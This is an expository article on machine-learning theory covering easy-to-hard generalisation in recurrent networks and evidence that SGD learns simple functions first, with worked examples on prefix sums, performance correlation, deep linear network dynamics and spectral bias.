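# Easy-to-hard generalisation in neural networks: learning simple functions first, and solving harder problems with more computation

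## Background: simple functions, hard problems and extra computation

Easy-to-hard generalisation is the ability of a neural network to solve problems harder than any in its training set. Researchers use "easy before hard" for a different idea, that a network learns simple functions of its data before complex ones during training.

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) gives evidence that training fits simple functions first and more complex ones later. Early in training, a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, accounts for nearly all of the network's success. The test data come from the same source as the training data and are no harder.

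Other researchers study whether a network can solve harder problems than those it trained on, for instance a large maze after training only on small ones. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, found that some networks can, if one block of layers runs more times during the test than it did in training. On its project page, the group at the University of Maryland describes a network that trained on 9×9 mazes and solved 201×201 mazes, using orders of magnitude more computation. Such models lose accuracy when they run for too long, a known problem that *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) still lists alongside the gain from extra computation.

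The first finding does not imply the second. "Simple" describes a function, whereas "hard" describes an instance of a problem. A network could learn simple functions before complex ones, finish training with no errors on small mazes and still fail on every large one, because the order of learning does not determine what the final function does with inputs unlike the training data. We also cannot infer the order in which a network learned its method from its success on large mazes. A bias towards simple functions might still lead training to a general rule, since a general rule is often shorter to state than a table of special cases. That depends on what counts as simple for a network, and one of the cases below is a counterexample.

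### Networks, weights and SGD

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *a* from the layer before and computes σ(*Wa* + *b*), where *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a list of offsets called biases, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Without σ, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Higham and Higham (2018), in *Deep Learning*, an introduction for applied mathematicians, build a small network that sorts points on a plane into two categories. It takes two numbers as input and passes them through layers of two, three and two units, which have 6, 9 and 8 adjustable numbers, 23 in all. People often call all of these numbers "weights", including the biases.

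Training means choosing the weights so that the outputs come close to known correct answers. Let *p* stand for the whole list of weights and C_i(*p*) for the error on training example *i*. Higham and Higham use half the squared distance between the output and the correct answer. The gradient ∇C_i(*p*) lists how fast that error rises as each weight rises. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks an example at random and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

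*p* → *p* − η ∇C_i(*p*)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The procedure then picks another example and repeats, usually many thousands of times. Most programs average the gradient over a small batch of examples at each step. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch. Higham and Higham point out that a step that lowers the error on one example may raise it on others, so progress is noisy.

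In their experiments on easy and hard problems, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained the maze and chess networks with plain SGD and the bit-string networks with Adam, a related method that scales the step separately for each weight.

### A running example: the prefix sum modulo two

The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the output is a string of the same length. Each output bit is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For the input 1,0,0,1 the answer is 1,1,1,0:

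| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ones so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Output bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each output can be computed from the last one by flipping it whenever the next input bit is a 1, so there is no need to recount from the beginning at every position. This method makes one update per bit, and each update depends on the one before, so a 4-bit string takes four updates in a row and a 512-bit string takes 512. In *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) published sets of such strings from 16 to 512 bits long. They call the longer strings harder because an ordinary algorithm must do more work to solve them.

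In this task, the last output bit depends on every input bit. Changing the first bit of 1,0,0,1 to 0, for example, flips every bit of the output, from 1,1,1,0 to 0,0,0,1. If the input bits are fair coin flips, a network that can't access one of them can only guess the last output bit.

The answer can also be computed by updating every position at the same time, rather than step by step. In the first round, each position adds, modulo two, the value one place to its left, so 1,0,0,1 becomes 1,1,0,1. In the second round, each position adds the value two places to its left, which gives the answer, 1,1,1,0. The distance doubles with every round, so 512 bits take nine rounds. This method performs more additions in total, but fewer of them have to be done in sequence.

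A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can be quicker still, because its attention mechanism lets each position draw on many others at once. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single transformer layer can do the whole task for strings of a given length. Attention adds up the ones in one step, and the rest of the layer turns each count into odd or even. So step-by-step methods need more sequential steps for a longer string, but the task itself does not require them.

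### Testing inside and outside the training distribution

An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same source as the training examples, while an out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different source. A network that had only memorised its training strings would fail even the in-distribution test, because there are about 4.3 billion strings of 32 bits and Schwarzschild and colleagues worked with sets of 10,000. Both types of network they compared got more than 99 per cent of new strings right. The networks in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), a follow-up from much the same group, also came close to 100 per cent on 32-bit strings held back from training.

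Testing a network on 40-bit strings after training it on 32-bit strings is out-of-distribution by construction, because no test string could have appeared in training. All easy-to-hard tests are out-of-distribution in this way, but an out-of-distribution test can also change the source of the data without making the problems longer.

Liu and colleagues tested both changes. They trained transformers on strings of length 100 in which about half the bits were ones, and the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 per cent accurate on new strings of the same sort. Accuracy fell when the share of ones moved away from half, and it dropped sharply at lengths that were not in the training data. They explain that the transformers count the ones and then look up whether the count is odd. Random strings of length 100 nearly always contain between 35 and 65 ones, so the training data has almost no examples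 from which the look-up step could learn the answer for a count of 90.

They offer this as a likely explanation and did not inspect the networks' internals to confirm it, though the failures fit it well. If it is right, ordinary training produced a compact rule that is nearly faultless on familiar strings but does not extend to unfamiliar ones. An LSTM, an older design that reads the string one bit at a time and carries a memory forward, kept perfect accuracy on both tests.

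### Why a feed-forward network runs out of steps

In a feed-forward network, the signal passes through each layer once, and the designer fixes the number of layers in advance. Extra time during testing does not help, because the network has no layers left to run.

In the prefix-sum networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues, each convolutional layer combines the value at each position with the values of its two immediate neighbours. Information therefore moves at most one place per layer, and at most 44 places in a network of 44 such layers. In a 48-bit string, the first three bits are more than 44 places from the last, so they cannot influence the final output, and the network has to guess it. Fixing this requires more layers, or layers with a wider reach, because training cannot change how far information can travel.

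Reusing layers removes the fixed limit. The recurrent version of the same network runs a block of four layers repeatedly, using the same weights in each iteration. One layer comes before the block and three come after it, so ten iterations give an effective depth of 1 + 10 × 4 + 3 = 44 layers. An eleventh iteration increases the depth to 48 without adding weights, which is enough to carry the first bit of a 48-bit string to the last position. But if training stopped at ten iterations, the eleventh may not help. The extra depth makes the right answer reachable, but the block must also have learned an operation that still makes progress when repeated.

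"Recurrent" here differs from its older use for designs such as the LSTM, which take one step per item of input, so the length of the input sets the number of steps. The recurrent block works on the whole string or maze at every iteration, and the number of iterations can be chosen freely.

Counting layers is a rough way to count steps, because one layer can contain several operations in sequence. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead count the longest chain of elementary operations, each taking at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two steps. In a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output, the layers contribute 2, 4 and 3 steps, for a total of nine. Widening both hidden layers to eight units adds dozens of multiplications but lengthens the chain only to eleven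 steps, because the multiplications run in parallel. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model, they calculate that producing each new token (a word or piece of a word) takes a chain of at most 11,662 steps, even with the longest input the model accepts.

Complexity theory gives a more general form of the limit. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier proofs that feed-forward networks can do no more than circuits with a constant number of steps, provided the networks have fixed depth, fixed precision and a width that grows only moderately with the input. Most theorists believe that such circuits cannot solve some problems that have fast sequential solutions, though nobody has proved it. The restriction does not apply to networks that repeat layers, or to language models that write out intermediate steps and read them back in.

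Slow growth in depth is sometimes enough. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) study transformers with *s* initial layers, *r* middle layers that repeat *d*(*n*) times on an input of length *n*, and *t* final layers, for a total depth of *s* + *r*·*d*(*n*) + *t*. They prove that it is enough for *d*(*n*) to grow like the logarithm of *n* to recognise any regular language (a class of string patterns that includes "an odd number of ones") and to decide whether a path joins two points in a graph. The prefix sum modulo two is easy by the standards of this theory, as the one-layer transformer shows. It is demanding for the convolutional networks because each of their layers combines information only from nearby positions.

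### What "harder" means

Size is the most convenient measure of difficulty because anyone can check that a string has 44 bits or that a maze is 13×13. But it is only loosely related to the work needed to solve a problem. The maze generator that Schwarzschild and colleagues used produces solution paths of very uneven length, so a large maze whose start is near its end may need less search than a small one with a winding route.

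The number of reasoning steps is a measure of difficulty closer to what extra iterations could supply. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu and colleagues illustrate it with Sudoku, where the grid size is fixed. In an easy puzzle, many blanks can be filled independently. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so the solver has to fill them in sequence. Several easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but adding solvers speeds up only the easy ones. However, the number of steps depends on the method. A 512-bit prefix sum can take 512 steps or nine, so a step count means little unless the method is specified.

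For many problems, researchers know of no procedure whose steps they could count, so they use human ratings of difficulty instead. Schwarzschild and colleagues took chess puzzles from Lichess, a free chess server that rates puzzles the way it rates players. A puzzle's rating rises when people fail to solve it and falls when they succeed. They trained networks on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested them on 100,000 rated above that. Every board is 8×8, so the harder puzzles are not larger. They concede that the ratings may be a weak proxy for the computation a puzzle takes.

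Work on language models relies on similar labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) uses MATH, a collection of competition problems with five difficulty levels, and treats levels 1 to 3 as easy and 4 and 5 as hard. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) uses school grade, and its largest gap is between third-grade and college questions in science and mathematics. A college question may be hard for people only because it requires a fact that few of them know, and running a network for longer does not supply that fact.

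## The experiment in which networks first learn a linear classifier

Researchers suspected for years that training fits simple patterns before complicated ones. When NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, accepted Nakkiran and colleagues' paper, the area chair wrote that there was already much "folklore knowledge" of this kind and praised them for formalising it. Two years earlier, *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) had compared training on real images with training on noise. A network can fit pure noise only by memorising it, so any difference in training suggests that the network does something else with real images. Arpit and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 images. It got many images right from almost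 every start and others wrong from almost every start. When they replaced the images with noise, the examples differed in difficulty about as much as expected by chance. They conjecture that the easy images fit simple patterns, which the network reliably finds within one epoch.

They also replaced between 20 and 80 per cent of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels. To estimate how complicated the learned function was, they searched for tiny changes to the pixels of held-out images that would alter the network's answer. The share of images with such a change, which they call the critical sample ratio, rose during training, sharply so once the network moved on to the random labels.

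These experiments are good evidence that real patterns come before noise, but they leave open which patterns come first. The critical sample ratio also depends on how the network treats altered images, which are not part of the data. Nakkiran and colleagues wanted a measure that uses only the network's predictions on ordinary test examples, and that compares them with the predictions of one particular simple function. (The conference proceedings list Nakkiran and colleagues in a different order, with Kalimeris first, so the same work can appear under that name.)

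### Performance correlation

If a network and a linear classifier each get 80 per cent of test examples right, they may be right about the same examples or about rather different ones. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases, so Nakkiran and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Let *Y* stand for the correct label, *F* for the network's prediction and *L* for the linear classifier's prediction. The entropy H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits. With two equally common labels it is 1 bit. Mutual information is the amount by which a prediction reduces this uncertainty:

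I(*F*;*Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y*|*F*)

Here H(*Y*|*F*) is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows the prediction. If the classifier is right 80 per cent of the time on both labels, this uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits, so the prediction carries 0.278 bits of information about the label. A perfect classifier's prediction carries 1 bit, and a coin flip carries none.

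The conditional version, I(*F*;*Y*|*L*), is what the network's prediction adds for someone who already knows the linear classifier's prediction. Performance correlation is the rest of the network's success, the part that the linear classifier accounts for:

μ(*F*;*L*) = I(*F*;*Y*) − I(*F*;*Y*|*L*)

If the two classifiers always make the same prediction, *F* adds nothing to *L*, and μ is the full 0.278 bits. Now suppose instead that their errors are independent given the label. They are both right on 64 per cent of examples and both wrong on 4 per cent, so they agree on 68 per cent. We can calculate μ for this case with an equivalent formula from the conference version of Nakkiran and colleagues' paper, μ = I(*F*;*L*) − I(*F*;*L*|*Y*). I(*F*;*L*|*Y*) is zero because the errors are independent, and I(*F*;*L*) is 0.096 bits if both classifiers predict each class equally often. The linear classifier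 then accounts for only about a third of the network's success, although it is just as accurate.

One reviewer of Nakkiran and colleagues' paper worried that μ might be much the same if the network began by learning exactly the examples that the linear classifier gets wrong. It would in fact be very different. If both classifiers are right 80 per cent of the time and never make a mistake on the same example, they must be right whenever they agree. The two predictions together are therefore more informative than their separate scores suggest, which makes μ slightly negative.

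| Where *F* and *L* make mistakes | What *F* adds once *L* is known (bits) | μ (bits) | μ as a share of I(*F*;*Y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same examples | 0 | 0.278 | 1.00 |
| Independently, given the label | 0.182 | 0.096 | 0.34 |
| Never on the same example | 0.322 | −0.044 | −0.16 |

The same reviewer asked why the authors did not simply use I(*F*;*L*), the information that the two predictions share. They answered that a network might copy the linear classifier but flip some of its answers at random. With enough flips, I(*F*;*L*) is small, which would wrongly make the two seem to have little in common. But *F* carries no information about the label beyond what *L* carries, so μ equals I(*F*;*Y*), and the linear classifier accounts for all of the network's success. The reviewer accepted these explanations.

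Swapping *F* and *L* leaves μ unchanged, so a high μ alone does not show which classifier is simpler. Nor does it show that the network works in the same way as the linear classifier. μ also does not measure any part of the network's behaviour that does not help to predict the label. Nakkiran and colleagues stress that the boundary between the network's two answers may be far from straight, even early in training. They illustrate this with a small network trained on points lying almost along a line. After a few hundred steps, the boundary bends sharply in regions with no data, while a linear classifier still agrees closely with the network on the data.

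### Four tasks and three phases of training

The experiment tested the idea on four tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Two other tasks used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One was to separate animals from objects. The other was to separate the first five classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) from the last five (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). This last grouping is arbitrary, and the best linear classifier gets only about 58 per cent of the images right.

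In the last task, which is artificial, each input *x* is a list of 100 random numbers. Its label is the sign of ⟨*w*,*x*⟩ + sin⟨*w*′,*x*⟩, where ⟨*w*,*x*⟩ is the sum of the numbers in *x*, weighted by *w*. The two lists of weights, *w* and *w*′, are perpendicular. A linear classifier can use ⟨*w*,*x*⟩ to get about 80 per cent of the labels right, but it cannot reproduce the sine term.

Nakkiran and colleagues used a network with four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones for the images, and a network with two layers of 256 units for the artificial task. They trained with plain SGD, without dropout, weight decay or other techniques that might push the network towards simple solutions. They used small learning rates, 0.001 and 0.01, to look closely at the early part of training. They ran each experiment ten times from random starting weights and estimated μ on the test set.

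Three of the tasks have a single best linear classifier, so for those the researchers trained *L* on the correct labels. In the task with the first and last five classes, several linear classifiers do about equally well, and the one that the network resembles could depend on its starting weights. For that task, they trained *L* to imitate the network at the step when it first matched the best linear performance. This makes *L* and the network more likely to agree, although the researchers measured μ on test images that they had not used to fit *L*.

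Training went through the same three phases in all four tasks. In the early phase, μ and I(*F*;*Y*) rose closely together, so the linear classifier *L* accounted for most of the network's success. This phase ended at a step called T₀, when the network first performed as well as *L*. In the middle phase, the network kept improving but μ levelled off near I(*L*;*Y*), so *L* did not account for the further gains. In the overfitting phase, the network fitted the rest of the training set while its test accuracy stayed about the same, and μ did not fall.

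We should expect μ to stop rising, because it can never exceed I(*L*;*Y*). More interestingly, it does not fall afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues take this as evidence that the network retains the simple classifier, which could help explain why it still does well on new data after overfitting. But high final accuracy would produce part of the same result. If a network classified every test example correctly, its predictions would contain all the information in *L* about the label, whatever the network had learned first. The task with the first and last five classes is a better test of retention, because the small network's accuracy there stays below about 70 per cent.

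### How much the linear classifier accounts for

Any two fairly accurate classifiers overlap to some extent, so a high μ could have little to do with linearity. To check this, Nakkiran and colleagues replaced *L* with what they call a null model. It is a random classifier that gives the correct label with a fixed probability and otherwise guesses, with the probability set so that it carries as much information as *L*. Its mistakes are independent of the network's mistakes, as in the 0.34 case above. They then compared the share of the network's success at T₀ that each classifier accounts for:

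| Task | Accuracy of the best linear classifier | Share with linear classifier | Share with null model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0–4 against 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals against objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first five against last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Artificial task with a sine | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The paper's main text gives 0.80 and 0.31 for the first five classes against the last five. Its appendix gives those figures for animals against objects, as in the table here, and gives 0.74 and 0.02 for the first five against the last five. The appendix is probably right, because the null model's share depends only on accuracy, and at 58 per cent accuracy that share is about 0.03.

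The linear classifier does much better than the null model on every task. The gap is smallest on MNIST, where even a random classifier of the right accuracy accounts for half of the network's success. But Nakkiran and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they claim that the early gains come "almost entirely" from a function correlated with a linear classifier, because by T₀ between a fifth and about a quarter of the network's information about the labels is missing from *L*.

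The null model is also easy to beat, because it makes its mistakes at random. Arpit and colleagues found that some images are easy from almost any starting point and others are hard. If so, two sensible classifiers will tend to make mistakes on the same images even when neither is linear. A stricter test would compare *L* with a non-linear classifier of the same accuracy, such as one that looks up the most similar training images. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the gap between 0.80 and 0.31 is due to linearity and how much to some images being harder than others.

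### Small networks in place of the linear classifier

If training moves from simple functions to complex ones more generally, the same pattern should appear with simple models that are not linear. Nakkiran and colleagues looked for it in an 18-layer ResNet, a convolutional network with connections that let the signal skip layers. The ResNet distinguished the first five classes from the last five with more than 90 per cent accuracy. As simple models they used convolutional networks with 2, 4 and 6 layers, trained to imitate the finished ResNet's predictions. They trained all the networks using SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, so this experiment does not test plain SGD.

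The 2-layer network accounted for 0.68 of the ResNet's success at the step when the ResNet first matched it, compared with 0.20 for a null model of the same accuracy. The figures were 0.72 against 0.31 for 4 layers, and 0.72 against 0.40 for 6 layers. The three curves of μ over training all started close to I(*F*;*Y*) and then levelled off one after another.

The order in which the curves level off is weak evidence on its own, because μ can keep rising for longer when the simple model is more accurate. The deeper of the small networks are more accurate, as the rising null-model figures imply. How closely μ follows the ResNet's performance before levelling off is more informative. By this measure, the phases are less distinct for the 4- and 6-layer networks than for the 2-layer network and the linear classifier. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that imitating the finished ResNet may not produce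 the small network that best explains its earlier stages, and that the number of layers may be an imperfect measure of simplicity. The second suggestion seems likely, since even a 6-layer network can learn very simple functions.

They leave the right measure of complexity as an open question, and write that it might depend on the data, the architecture and even the starting weights. So the title's claim about "increasing complexity" is well supported for the step from linear to non-linear, but less so for later steps.

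### A theorem about keeping the simple solution

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, in one artificial setting, a network keeps the simple solution even when it fits every training example, including the mislabelled ones.

Each data point has a label, +1 or −1, and a list of *d* numbers, nearly all of them zero. The first number equals the label with probability 1 − *p* and its opposite with probability *p*. One other number, in a random position, is 1 and is unrelated to the label. The simple rule is to use the first number as the predicted label, which is correct for a fraction 1 − *p* of points.

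A linear classifier could also memorise the training set. The number of training points, *n*, is much smaller than the square root of *d*, so it is very likely that no two of them have their random 1 in the same position. The weight at each of these positions can then store the label of one training point. A classifier that used only these weights would get every training point right but do no better than chance on new ones.

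The theorem concerns a linear classifier that SGD trains to minimise squared error. The starting weight on the first number must not be too far below zero, and the other starting weights must all be smaller in magnitude than 1 − 2*p* by a fixed margin. Then, with high probability, accuracy on the training set approaches 100 per cent and accuracy on new points approaches 1 − *p*, the same as the simple rule's.

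The proof is easier to follow with *p* = 0.1. Every training point affects the weight on the first number, which settles near 1 − 2*p* = 0.8. This weight gives a point a score of 0.8 in the direction of the correct label if its first number matches the label, and −0.8 if it doesn't. The target score is 1, so the weight on the point's own position supplies the difference, which is 0.2 for a matching point and 1.8 for a mismatched one, and the classifier fits the whole training set. But a new point nearly always has its random 1 in a position that no training point used, where the weight has kept its starting value. That value is too small to outweigh 0.8, so the first number determines the answer, which is right 90 per cent of the time.

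The theorem covers a narrow case in which each point has its own position, so memorising one does no harm to the others. Real images overlap far more than these points do. The classifier is also linear throughout, so the theorem does not cover the move from a linear function to a more complex one, or explain why a network would find the simple solution first. A reviewer of Nakkiran and colleagues' paper called the theorem "only a toy example" with little relevance to the rest of the work.

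The theorem shows that the starting point matters, and Nakkiran and colleagues found something similar in a small non-linear network. They compared two sets of starting weights, both with 88 per cent accuracy on the training set. They got the first by running 100 steps of SGD from a random start, and the second by fitting the network to the training data together with randomly labelled points. Further training from the second set fitted the training data more closely but did not improve accuracy on new data.

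### Open questions and later evidence

They used tasks with two classes because a linear classifier is then the natural simplest model and mutual information is easier to estimate. They report similar preliminary results with more classes. They say they do not know why the early phase is close to linear, a question other researchers have since worked on. One reviewer asked for measurements of μ where the effect should disappear, such as with bad starting weights, a different optimiser or an unusual parameterisation of the network, which would help show which ingredients are necessary. Another reviewer, even after the authors replied, was not convinced that the observations were new, since earlier work had found that networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones.

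In the conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Mangalam and Prabhu that provides some independent support. Mangalam and Prabhu found that networks first learn to classify the examples that simpler models can also learn. They studied the difficulty of examples, whereas μ compares whole classifiers.

Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, showed that networks can go through an even earlier phase, in which they give the same answer to every input. With squared error, the best such answer is the average of the training labels. They proved that this phase comes first in a class of linear networks with bias terms, and observed it in convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Performance correlation could not have detected it, because a constant answer carries no information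 about the label and μ is therefore zero. The linear phase becomes visible only once the network starts to distinguish between inputs.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that networks first use the means and covariances of their inputs and only later use more complicated statistics. One of their examples is a single linear classifier whose boundary rotates during training as it uses more of these statistics. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that this model "is not really learning increasingly complex functions", since the boundary is a straight line at every stage. So evidence that a network uses increasingly complicated information about its data is not automatically evidence that its function is becoming more complicated.

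The evidence on transformers concerns the general tendency to learn simple functions first, more than the linear classifier in particular. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites 2024 work that found this tendency in models similar to BERT, an early transformer for language. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) accepts that transformers and language models have a simplicity bias, but argues that in modern networks the bias depends on design choices, particularly the non-linear function applied in each layer. If that is right, a result for one architecture may not hold for another.

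*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) is the closest of these newer studies in method. It uses conditional mutual information to study transformers as they learn arithmetic. When learning to add four numbers, the model started with the strongest direct correlation between input and output digits. It learned the lower digits only after it had partly learned the higher ones and the carries into them, whereas people learn to add starting from the units. The model's learning order fits the idea that training begins with the easiest signal to learn. The authors treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they did not directly identify how the model represents a carry.

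## Why gradient descent fits simple parts sooner, and what "simple" means

Explanations of the early linear phase depend on what "simple" means, and researchers have derived a learning order from at least four definitions. The simple part of a task may be a direction in the data that strongly predicts the labels, a pattern that varies slowly from one input to the next, a term that introduces few new variables, or a regularity that appears in averages and pairwise correlations. All four derivations start from the fact that gradient descent takes larger steps where the gradient is larger. A network therefore first learns whatever produces large gradients at the start of training, and the definitions differ on what that is.

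### Strong directions first

A deep linear network has two or more layers of weights but no nonlinear function between them. With two layers it computes *ŷ* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*. A single layer could compute the same function, but the two-layer network learns differently because its output depends on products of weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived a formula for the course of its training. They used singular value decomposition to split the table of correlations between inputs and outputs into separate modes. Each mode links one pattern across the inputs with one pattern across the outputs, and its strength, *s*, measures how closely the two go together in the training data. In this theory, the simple parts of a task are the modes with large *s*.

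*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates modes with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose a network receives the name of one of these and has to list its properties. Both animals can move, both plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. One mode separates animals from plants, and another treats all four items alike. Each has a strength of √3, or about 1.73. Two weaker modes, each of strength 1, separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

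Let *a* be the weight that carries a mode into the hidden layer, and *b* the weight that carries it out again. The network's version of the mode has strength *u* = *ab*, which should end up equal to *s*. A change in *a* affects the output only through *b*, so *a* moves at a rate proportional to *b*(*s* − *ab*). In the same way, *b* moves at a rate proportional to *a*(*s* − *ab*). If *a* and *b* start out equal, then

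τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. From a small starting value *u*₀, this gives

*u*(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*u*₀)

While *u* is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2*s*/τ, so a stronger mode soon becomes larger than a weaker one. A mode takes about (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε) to grow from a tiny strength ε to within ε of *s*, so doubling *s* roughly halves the learning time.

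In the example with four items, if every mode starts at a strength of one millionth, the mode that separates animals from plants reaches half its final strength at 4.1τ, and the mode that separates the canary from the salmon does so at 6.9τ. The changes are abrupt. The animal–plant mode climbs from 10 to 90 per cent of its final strength between 3.5τ and 4.8τ, and at 4.8τ the canary–salmon mode is still at 1.4 per cent. For a while, then, the network separates animals from plants but gives the canary and the salmon nearly the same properties.

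This order depends on having more than one layer. In a one-layer network that starts from zero and trains on the same data, a mode of strength *s* grows as *u*(*t*) = *s*(1 − e^(−*t*/τ)), so every mode, strong or weak, reaches half its strength at 0.69τ.

To test the formula, Saxe and colleagues made a dataset of 32 items with 1,000 features each, related like species on a family tree. They trained a linear network from small random weights, and a network with a nonlinear function (tanh) in its hidden layer. Both followed the predicted curves fairly well, though with some delay. Saxe and colleagues warn that how well the nonlinear network matches the theory probably depends on the problem. Their 2018 paper also compares the theory with an earlier simulation by other researchers, in which a nonlinear network learned the properties of animals and plants. Its internal representations separated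 animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and then the individual items.

The formula assumes squared error, a small learning rate, uncorrelated inputs and small starting weights. Small starting weights matter a great deal because they give strong modes the long period of exponential growth they need to get far ahead of weak ones.

### Before any distinction, the average

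The mode that treats all four items alike outputs the average of their properties for each one. Rubruck and colleagues found that networks give this constant answer at the start of training, and they call it the optimal constant solution. In the example, this mode is exactly as strong as the one that separates animals from plants, so a linear network without biases would learn both at once and would start to distinguish between items as soon as its outputs began to change.

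A bias in the first layer breaks the tie because it works like an extra input that always equals 1, which makes all the inputs more alike. With four items, it raises the strength of the constant mode from √3 to √15, or about 3.87, and leaves the other modes unchanged. The constant mode then reaches half its final level at about 1.8τ, long before the network separates animals from plants at 4.1τ. This happens even if the bias starts at zero, because training can change it quickly.

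Correlated inputs can have the same effect. Rubruck and colleagues trained convolutional networks without biases on handwritten digits, and the networks still went through a constant phase. The images share features, such as a mostly empty background, that act like a constant input. When the researchers placed each class of digit in a separate part of a larger image, so that images from different classes no longer overlapped, the constant phase disappeared.

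The researchers also tested people, who spent three days learning which plants belonged to which planets. Some plants belonged to many planets and others to only one. The test measured how often people correctly left out plants that did not belong. A learner who always gives the average answer will often choose the common plants for planets where they do not belong. People often made this mistake early in training, as did the networks, and a second group of participants showed the same pattern. Linear networks without biases can learn the task without going through this phase.

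The comparison is only qualitative, and the authors say they cannot tell whether the human tendency comes from the learner or from similarities between the pictures. People might also choose common answers deliberately while they are still unsure. The result therefore shows that people and networks behave similarly early in learning, but it is weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

### Low frequencies first

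A function has a high frequency if its output rises and falls many times over a small range of inputs. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues trained networks to fit a sum of waves of different frequencies. In one version all the waves had the same height, and in another the height rose with frequency, from 0.1 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. In both versions the networks fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when those waves were the smallest. This tendency is called spectral bias.

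The usual explanation looks at how learning from one example changes the output for another. Let *f*(*x*ᵢ) be the network's output for example *i*, and let *p*ₖ be the *k*th weight. A small step to correct the error on example *j* changes the output for example *i* in proportion to

*K*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ (∂*f*(*x*ᵢ)/∂*p*ₖ)(∂*f*(*x*ⱼ)/∂*p*ₖ)

The table of these numbers, *K*, is the neural tangent kernel. It is large for pairs of examples whose outputs depend on the weights in a similar way. If *e* is the list of current errors on the training examples, then gradient descent with a small learning rate η on squared error gives

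d*e*/d*t* = −η*Ke*

Multiplying some patterns of error by *K* changes their size but not their shape. These patterns are the eigenvectors of *K*, and the factor by which *K* multiplies each one is its eigenvalue, λ. Any list of errors is a sum of such patterns, and each pattern shrinks separately, as e^(−ηλ*t*).

Take two similar inputs, with *K*₁₁ = *K*₂₂ = 0.505 and *K*₁₂ = *K*₂₁ = 0.495. If the output is too high by the same amount on both, correcting either error also reduces the other, and the eigenvalue is 0.505 + 0.495 = 1. If the output is too high on one and too low by the same amount on the other, each correction nearly undoes the other, and the eigenvalue is 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01. An error falls to 1 per cent of its starting size in time ln(100)/(ηλ), which is 4.6/η for the shared error and 460/η for the opposite errors. When the shared error has fallen to 1 per cent, about 95 per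 cent of the opposite errors remains. To remove them, the network has to change its output sharply between two similar inputs, which requires a function with high frequencies.

*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) quantifies this for very wide, shallow networks. The time needed to learn a wave of frequency *k* grows like *k*², so a wave with ten times the frequency takes about a hundred times as long. The same paper shows that two-layer networks without biases cannot represent some functions with odd frequencies, however low. A slowly varying function is therefore easy to learn only if the network's architecture can represent it.

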